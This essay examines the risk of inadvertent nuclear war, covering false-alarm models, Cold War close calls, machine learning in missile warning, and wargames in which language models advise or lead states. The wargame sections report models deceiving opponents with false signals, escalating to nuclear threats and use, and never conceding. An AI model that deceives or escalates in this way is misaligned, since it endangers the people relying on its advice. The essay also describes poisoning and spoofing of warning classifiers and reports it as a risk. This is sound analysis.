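If checking an alarm takes three minutes on average, 3.6 per cent of alarms are still unresolved after ten minutes and 19 per cent after five. Halving the decision time from ten minutes to five therefore makes an unresolved alarm about five times as likely.

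In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) applied a model of the warning and launch sequence to NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning in a crisis, as evidence suggested both expected to, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

A rough calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. Between 1977 and 1983 NORAD held 43 to 255 lowest-level conferences a year, averaging about 143. These were probably only the ones called to evaluate a possible threat, since Podvig reports some 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year when routine ones are included. At 143 a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 conferences. If each check took three minutes on average, the chance that at least one alarm would outlast a ten-minute window is about 34 per cent, rising to about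 89 per cent for a five-minute window. An unresolved alarm would lead to war only if someone decided to launch.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) included in their model the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders would launch. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of values.

| Input | Range | Basis |
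|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | The Cuban crisis, the clearest case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban crisis |
| Lowest-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| More serious alarms | None or two a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Average checking time | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| US decision time, land-based missiles, two sensors required | 8 to 22.5 minutes, most likely about 15 | Wallace and colleagues |
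| Russian decision time, submarine missiles | 0 to 1 minute, most likely 0 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance of launch if a serious alarm reaches leaders in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | No known cases |

In the preprint of their paper, the median estimate of the yearly probability of war from a false alarm was 0.9 per cent and the mean was about 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. Crises were rare and short in the model but accounted for about half the risk.

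Barrett and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping each country's missile submarines far from the other's coasts. The median fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries did this and each could be confident that the other was doing so, and to 0.5 per cent if only one did. These comparisons are more useful than the totals because they depend less on the inputs nobody knows.

Several of those inputs are weak. The model treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, which Podvig's account of the Soviet system contradicts, at least for the Cold War. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential curve is based more on mathematical reasoning than on data. The curve also implies that an alarm still unresolved after ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one, but alarms that last that long are probably harder to resolve. With an average check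 of 3.5 minutes, only about one alarm in 4,000 should last 29 minutes, the time NORAD took to give its formal "no" on 3 June 1980. NORAD had only about 1,000 of the lowest-level alarms in those seven years. If an alarm counts as resolved only when everyone stops acting on it, the model may underestimate the chance that an alarm will remain unresolved throughout a long decision window.

The estimated chance of a launch in calm times rests on a single event, the Norwegian rocket, which Barrett and colleagues count as the only alarm known to have made a leader consider launching. With one alarm and no launch, their formula gives an average launch probability of one-third. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin's conference never happened, there are no cases, and the formula gives one-half. The estimate should be higher without the rocket, because an alarm that ends safely is some evidence of restraint.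 But one disputed event is very little evidence about how a president would behave.

Barrett and colleagues also compared their results with the historical record. Thirty-seven years without such a war would reject, with 95 per cent confidence, a yearly risk above 8 per cent, but would not rule out lower risks that most people would find intolerable.

### Luck or safeguards

Defenders of the safeguards can point out that people with access to independent data caught the American errors quickly, and that no alarm led anyone to prepare a launch. They can also cite less famous Soviet cases. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and the staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting official without telling his superiors.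 Every higher command centre received a warning of a Chinese attack, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Podvig thinks the Soviet plan to retaliate only after an attack had landed was perhaps the most important protection.

Chatham House argues that a series of disturbing close calls undermines the belief that deterrence explains why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the American alarms could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. In a statement published by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Theodore Postol, a physicist and co-author of the study of Petrov's alarm, notes that the 1995 rocket flew at a calm time. He thinks a similar mistake in a tense period would carry a very serious risk of nuclear war.

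A similar argument applies to conventional wars between the superpowers' allies and clients, none of which became a direct war between the superpowers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to "sometimes barely successful" management of a constantly high risk. That management depended partly on having hours to decide.

The hardest case to judge is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces flew extra reconnaissance missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness. In 1984 American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, warning in a secret report that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The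 World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes the report, which was released that year. More recently, the historian Simon Miles has used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that Moscow never expected an attack.

The two sides largely agree about what the aircraft did but disagree about whether Soviet leaders ordered these steps because they feared an attack or as a precaution during a large enemy exercise. The available documents do not settle this. The advisory board also noted that American officers learned of the Soviet measures and chose not to raise their own alert level. This looks like good judgment, but it was also partly luck, because the officers did not know how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

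The safeguards argument seems stronger for the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995, when several steps still separated the false signal from a launch. It is much weaker for a severe crisis. Officers dismissed false signals partly because they didn't believe anyone would attack that day, and a crisis would weaken that belief at every level of command at once. Few known false alarms have occurred during such a crisis.

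Two of the protections Podvig describes may also be fading. Russia's published doctrine now allows for launch on warning, and he expects false alarms to become more dangerous if Russia actually adopts that posture. The other protection was the poor quality of the Soviet warning system, which taught its operators to doubt its warnings. A much more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms but give operators less reason to question the next one.

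## AI in early warning

Militaries hope that machine learning, a kind of AI in which software finds patterns in examples, will make missile warning systems more reliable. It could dismiss many false alarms before they reach a commander and speed up the checks on the remaining alarms. But nobody has examples of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on.

### In service, planned and supposed

The United States has used automation in early warning since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces it from an early air-defence network, whose computers processed radar data, to the satellites of the 1970s, which automatically picked out missile exhaust from background clutter. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's system as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the data. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new data-processing software that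 Space Operations Command said was faster and more accurate, but such improvements do not require machine learning.

The best-documented American project that does use AI is called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A track is a series of detections that might come from a missile. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out at about five real events a month. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real one. The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025, but it is unclear whether that happened. In November 2026 Agahi was still describing what the software could do "if successful".

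Other American projects are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Pentagon was inviting bids for software to combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data, for use by human analysts or in automated workflows. The project concerns missile defence and threats in space, not nuclear retaliation. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

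Official and expert statements conflict on whether AI will enter nuclear command and control itself. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. Six months earlier, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Shanahan meant only the systems closest to the launch decision. Hays puts it more carefully, writing that Strategic Command is exploring AI but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate it where the critical decisions occur.

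Claims about AI in Russian and Chinese warning systems are mostly supposition. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, examines how Russian ideas of deterrence might shape the use of AI, but makes no claim about what Russia has put into its nuclear systems. China reportedly prefers technical remedies for false alarms, so machine learning would be an obvious choice for its new warning network. That is a guess about motives, not evidence that China has adopted machine learning. Both governments are so secretive about their warning systems that the lack of evidence proves little.

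Shanahan considers indirect influence much more likely, because AI in ordinary intelligence work can shape what leaders believe without their knowing. A case from spring 2026 supports him. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst had used a language model to produce the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The case did not involve a missile-warning system, but a similar report during a crisis could raise a government's estimate of the chance of attack, and so make the next false alarm more convincing.

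### How a classifier turns heat into a warning

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories. A simple one for missile warning could work like this:

1. A satellite's infrared sensor repeatedly measures the brightness of the scene below. Software subtracts the normal background and keeps any unusually bright spots.
2. The software links spots in successive images into a track.
3. It calculates features of the track, such as speed, altitude, direction and changes in brightness.
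4. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, z. It converts this into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
5. Tracks with high scores go to an operator as probable missiles. Those with low scores carry a flag or drop off the screen.
6. Other software combines the remaining tracks with radar data and intelligence, estimates how many missiles there are and where they are going, and gives a probability that the country is under attack.

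Engineers train the classifier by running it on thousands of past tracks that people have labelled real or false, and adjusting its weights until it makes fewer mistakes. The Space Force's software uses dozens of features. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed it, told the defence technology news site C4ISRNET that the software would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, who would make the decision.

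Recognising a missile is much easier than telling whether it is part of an attack. Countries launch missiles and rockets every month, so engineers can keep testing a missile classifier against real events. Judging whether a launch is a threat also requires political and military context, which Agahi notes an AI system may lack.

The published trial leaves doubt even about how reliably AI can recognise missiles. If its 100,000 tracks contained the usual proportion of real events, only about 83 were real. A classifier that found all 83 could still miss up to about 3.5 per cent of real launches, at 95 per cent confidence.

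### Where the classifier can fail

Because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, engineers would have to train an attack classifier on simulations, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The simulations would contain their designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the classifier might learn to dismiss a warning of only five. Stanislav Petrov dismissed such a warning in 1983 for much the same reason and was right, but an enemy who knew about such a rule could exploit it. Few data exist on real nuclear crises, as Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, and Zatsepina adds that many close calls may still be secret.

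A classifier can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. Stengel said that Northrop Grumman would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared. War would bring more sudden changes, such as burning fuel depots, damaged sensors and hundreds of conventional missiles in the air at once. Peacetime accuracy figures would therefore be less reliable during a war, when a mistake would matter most.

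An opponent could deliberately cause errors by feeding false signals to a sensor or network (spoofing) or by corrupting the training data (poisoning). Poisoning could, for example, teach the classifier to treat a certain kind of flight path as harmless. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) warn in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that machine learning is particularly susceptible to such attacks. A nuclear rival has little reason to fake an attack by its own missiles, since it might suffer real retaliation, but it has an obvious reason to hide a real attack. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight would have a reason to fake an attack by one on the other.

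Confidence scores can be misleading even without tampering. A score of 0.9 is well calibrated if 90 per cent of the tracks that receive it are real. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and its scores are well calibrated on those data. Among those tracks, one that scores 0.9 is nine times as likely to be real as false. In service, where false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to one, the odds that a track with the same score is real are 9 to 1,200, a probability of less than 1 per cent.

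Engineers can correct the scores for missile tracks because they know roughly how common real launches are, but they can't do this for nuclear attacks. Any percentage given for the chance of a nuclear attack would depend partly on someone's guess about the enemy's intentions, and a president would probably not know whose guess it was.

A single model that interprets both satellite and radar data could make the same mistake about both, so their agreement would no longer confirm an attack. Displaying only a combined score would also make it harder to spot a mismatch between screens and sensors like the one in June 1980. Neural networks, which are classifiers with very many weights, make this harder still because, as Messmer says, people struggle to work out how they reached a result.

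### Automation bias

These failures are more dangerous because operators don't reliably notice them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of omission, when people miss something the machine didn't report, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's advice despite evidence against it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simple flight simulation in which they watched gauges while performing other tasks. The gauges were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right about what the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed about 3 per cent of those events. When the aid gave wrong advice,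 students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The experiment shows that people check less when they have a good aid, so putting a human in charge of the final decision does not guarantee an independent check. It does not show that warning officers would do better without computers. The students could read every gauge themselves, but nobody could examine the raw infrared data behind thousands of tracks a month.

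During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Horowitz attributes the shootings to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

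Automation bias was only part of the problem. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, that the criteria for classifying a missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had paid too little attention to false alarms. Real targets were also extremely rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms, and the crew had too little time to check with anyone else before firing.

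In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to study who is most prone to automation bias. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public facing no real danger, so the effect may differ in size in a command centre. Still, the result is worrying because senior officials are likely to know something about AI without being experts, and a president probably won't train with a warning system every week, as warning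 officers can.

### The case that AI buys time

Some analysts expect AI to make early warning safer. Horowitz argues that faster pattern recognition could give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles take away, so they could think more deliberately. Messmer agrees that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

In the American timetable, analysts take about three minutes to assess a launch before they notify their commanders. If software cut this to one minute and nothing else changed, the president would have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Even instant assessment would add only three minutes, and a classifier cannot speed up the call to the president or make radar detect the warheads sooner.

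AI could help more by resolving false alarms sooner. In the earlier model of a race between checking and deciding, an average check of three minutes left 3.6 per cent of alarms unresolved after ten minutes. Cutting the average to two minutes would reduce that to 0.7 per cent. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. Some of these checks hardly need AI. A simple program that compared the command centres' screens with the sensor reports could have flagged the mismatch of June 1980 immediately.

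A military may also use the minutes these improvements save to respond sooner, and Hays warns that automation could lead it to bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first warning. Faster software allows longer deliberation only if commanders keep the same deadline and give the extra time to the person deciding.

Horowitz also thinks many pessimists assume that militaries will behave foolishly. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and they test new systems strictly. American forces have been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because they find it hard to validate. Leaders also want to control escalation themselves, which gives them a strong reason not to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. Relying on people carries risks too, since they make fatal mistakes when they are tired or badly trained.

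Zatsepina considers the optimistic scenarios unrealistic because they require transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. Her objection is convincing for uses that depend on cooperation, such as checking treaty compliance, but weaker for early warning, because a country doesn't need its rival's trust to find a broken sensor in its own network. Horowitz's argument about caution applies best to governments that feel secure. He accepts that countries worried about losing their nuclear forces, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation.

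### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz suggests that each of these views may be right at a different time. He compares how effective people think a technology is with how effective it really is, and describes three periods.

| Period | What people believe | Main danger in early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The system is better than it is | Officers accept a false alarm |
| Trust gap | The system is worse than it is | Officers ignore a correct finding that an alarm is false |
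| Calibration | Expectations match performance | Errors remain, but people are more likely to catch them |

People overtrust a new technology at first because they are excited about it. Accidents and disappointments then make them wary, even as the technology improves. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones. This preference probably hurt their army's performance. With enough experience, people learn what a system can and cannot do. Horowitz adds that a little undertrust may be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias.

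He presents the sequence as a conceptual model, and some technologies do not follow it. His survey with Kahn found a different order among individuals, with slight distrust among those who knew least about AI and overtrust among those who knew a little. The model and the survey are compatible, because the model describes attitudes to a technology over time and the survey compares people at a single moment. Together they suggest that a command centre could contain all three attitudes at once.

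Calibration also requires feedback. Operators of a missile classifier get feedback every month, when a track turns out to be a real launch or a false one. Operators of an attack classifier would see it correctly report "no attack" for years. They would learn a lot about how it performs in calm times, but almost nothing about how it would perform in a severe crisis. They could come to trust it fully without good evidence that they should. Frequent software updates would make this worse, because experience with one version may not apply to the next.

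### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation long before modern AI. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order, and in the mid-1980s they introduced the Perimeter system. According to Horowitz, by most accounts the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack, then check for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

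Specialists still disagree about how automatic the Soviet "Dead Hand" system was. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but chose one that left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. By his account, those officers could act only if leaders had activated the system in advance, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the leadership had failed. Other accounts give people a smaller role, and Horowitz notes that experts dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed and was on duty, but outsiders can't check what it now does.

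The United States also automated the delivery of launch orders. Horowitz compares Perimeter with the American system, which passed an order to distant commanders automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But explosions and a communications failure might have had a cause other than an attack, such as an accident at a weapons base during a crisis. If Hoffman is right, officers cut off from the outside world would then have had to decide whether their country had been destroyed. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to deter the United States.

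## AI models as advisers in simulated nuclear crises

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could affect a nuclear crisis by doing some of a military staff's paperwork. It would need no link to the weapons, and it could affect the crisis much earlier than Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built to pass on a launch order. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an imagined case in which an officer at US European Command gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Moscow. The model might summarise the intelligence, predict Russia's next move and draft options for the commander. If the summary left out a report that the troops were returning to barracks, the prediction and the options could both be wrong, and someone who read only the options would not know why.

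Official promises about the control of nuclear weapons do not cover AI models that only give advice. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel has said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he points out in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models already advise human strategists.

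### The first wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play out imaginary international crises. In each run, one model played eight nations, choosing from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

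Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model and found that its escalation was easy to reduce. Lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and the simulated nations took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if an instruction of fewer than 50 words can reduce a model's escalation this much, another could presumably increase it, and an officer in a hurry might write one without realising it.

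### Payne's 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which each model could learn about its opponent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional states, loosely based on the superpowers of about 1960. Alpha had the better nuclear arsenal, and Beta had the larger army and a risk-taking leader.

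Payne wrote seven scenarios. In two of them, a rising power challenged a declining one. The other five involved a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a standoff like the one over Berlin, a plot to overthrow the government, and a report that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike.

On each turn a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
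2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intended action, called a signal, and chose a real action, which could be different.

Both sides chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options. They saw only verbal descriptions, but each option had a hidden value, such as −95 for complete surrender, 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for limited nuclear use, 850 for a threat against cities and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained "territory" in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moved the action up by one to three rungs without the opponent knowing it was unintended.

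In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic strike. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its less severe choices. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when it was losing.

The widely cited 95 per cent figure is a share of games, not of decisions, and it is often misread. Singer (2026), for example, writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. Payne counts only 28 choices at rung 450 or higher before a game's last turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices. Payne's "tactical use" category also includes the rungs at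 850 and 950, which are threats, so a model could be counted in it without firing a weapon.

### Signals, deception and accidents

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent of the time at high levels. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about three-quarters of the time overall, and Gemini's did so only half the time. Gemini's written reasoning often described a reputation for unpredictability as useful.

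Payne calls the models' deception spontaneous, which seems too strong. The models had to choose a signal and an action separately and were told that the two could differ. According to his most detailed account of the rules, each model saw its opponent's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the current turn. It could still affect the sender's reputation later.

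The accidental escalations are a better parallel to real crises. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. They treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. Human governments don't necessarily do much better. India took two days to acknowledge the missile it fired into Pakistan by mistake in 2022.

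### What the deadlines did

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won. The table gives the average action on Payne's scale, which runs from −95 to 1,000, and leaves out wins from games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
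|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines made one of the three models, GPT-5.2, escalate more. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Without a deadline, its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. In the race for minerals, which had a deadline, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It then chose limited nuclear use and won. Claude and Gemini escalated about as much with a deadline as without one. Claude won less often with a deadline, largely because it lost all three of its games against GPT-5.2, whereas it had won all three without a deadline.

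These results are weak evidence about how time pressure affects people. A deadline in Payne's games meant a final turn with everything at stake, but the models went through the same three steps of reasoning as before, with no less time to think. A president with seven minutes must think quickly and will also soon lose the chance to launch his silo missiles, and the games bear only on the second of these problems.

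The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios than those without, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. The prompt for the first-strike scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and the one about the overthrow of the government included the line "all options must be considered". Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the deadline was not enforced. That suggests the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Running each scenario many times with and without a deadline would show how much difference it makes.

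If the effect is real, the danger of using a particular model would depend on how close the deadline was. A model that had given mild advice in years of exercises might recommend a nuclear strike in the last minutes of a crisis, when its users would have the least time to question it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The benchmark, which researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published in August 2026, is closer to an adviser's work. Each question describes a situation, names a real country and asks the model to recommend one of a few courses of action. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and the rest concern arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop that spread. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn these scenarios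 into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

Jensen and colleagues measured how often each model chose each option and how often it repeated its answer, because the questions have no right answers to grade against. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

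Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all models, this share averaged 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because countries' real nuclear doctrines differ and the models sometimes cited them.

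The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs produced the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different.

Payne's results differ partly because his games gave the models many chances to choose nuclear use. The games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance of at least one use in 31 choices would be about 47 per cent. A risk that seems small in a single answer can therefore become large over a long crisis. Repetition at that rate would not fully explain Payne's figure of 95 per cent, though, and the design of the games probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

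The benchmark did not test deadlines, but it tested the effect of adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 percentage points, and the largest increase for any model was 8 points. Alarming language alone therefore had a modest effect on single answers. This slightly strengthens the case that the deadlines in Payne's games had an effect beyond that of alarming language.

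### The model, the prompt or the game

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a prompt can change a model's advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a crisis against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition, even when its side was already winning comfortably. The same model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on the benchmark, and in Payne's games it never deliberately chose strategic nuclear war.

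Language affected how often some models recommended a launch. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93 per cent when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often included moral costs that were not in the prompt.

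Specialists disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. Touchent's Japanese results fit this explanation, since a model reasoning in Japanese may draw on different writing about nuclear weapons.

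League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the game instead. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players who set their own goals. The players found ways to end the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

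Payne's scoring supports their suspicion. The player who chose the higher rung gained territory, so a restrained player facing an aggressive one was bound to lose it. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns.

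### Would leaders listen?

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as evidence about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, is more hopeful. In his own simulations of realistic conflicts, including one over Taiwan, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose a conventional war. Exercises with human players led him to the same conclusion, but he had given the model insights from wargames, which makes the agreement less impressive.

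The objection about human behaviour matters less when judging a model as an adviser, because the aim is then to learn the model's own tendencies. A harder problem is that Payne's models were playing leaders, and a model told to win a game may write very differently from one asked to brief a general. Companies also keep replacing their models, and by August Touchent was already testing newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used.

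Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks the subject distracts from more realistic dangers. He argues that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also thinks no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment.

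Singer is probably right about handing over the decision, but advice can sway a leader without contradicting him, because it helps form his judgment. In experiments by Slovic and Post, adding a larger strike to the list of options led more people to choose the smaller one, and a language model that drafts options would be producing that list. A leader surrounded by flatterers may also welcome a model that agrees with him. Singer warns that AI can spread false information and cause miscalculation, and notes that AI-generated images have already misled heads of state.

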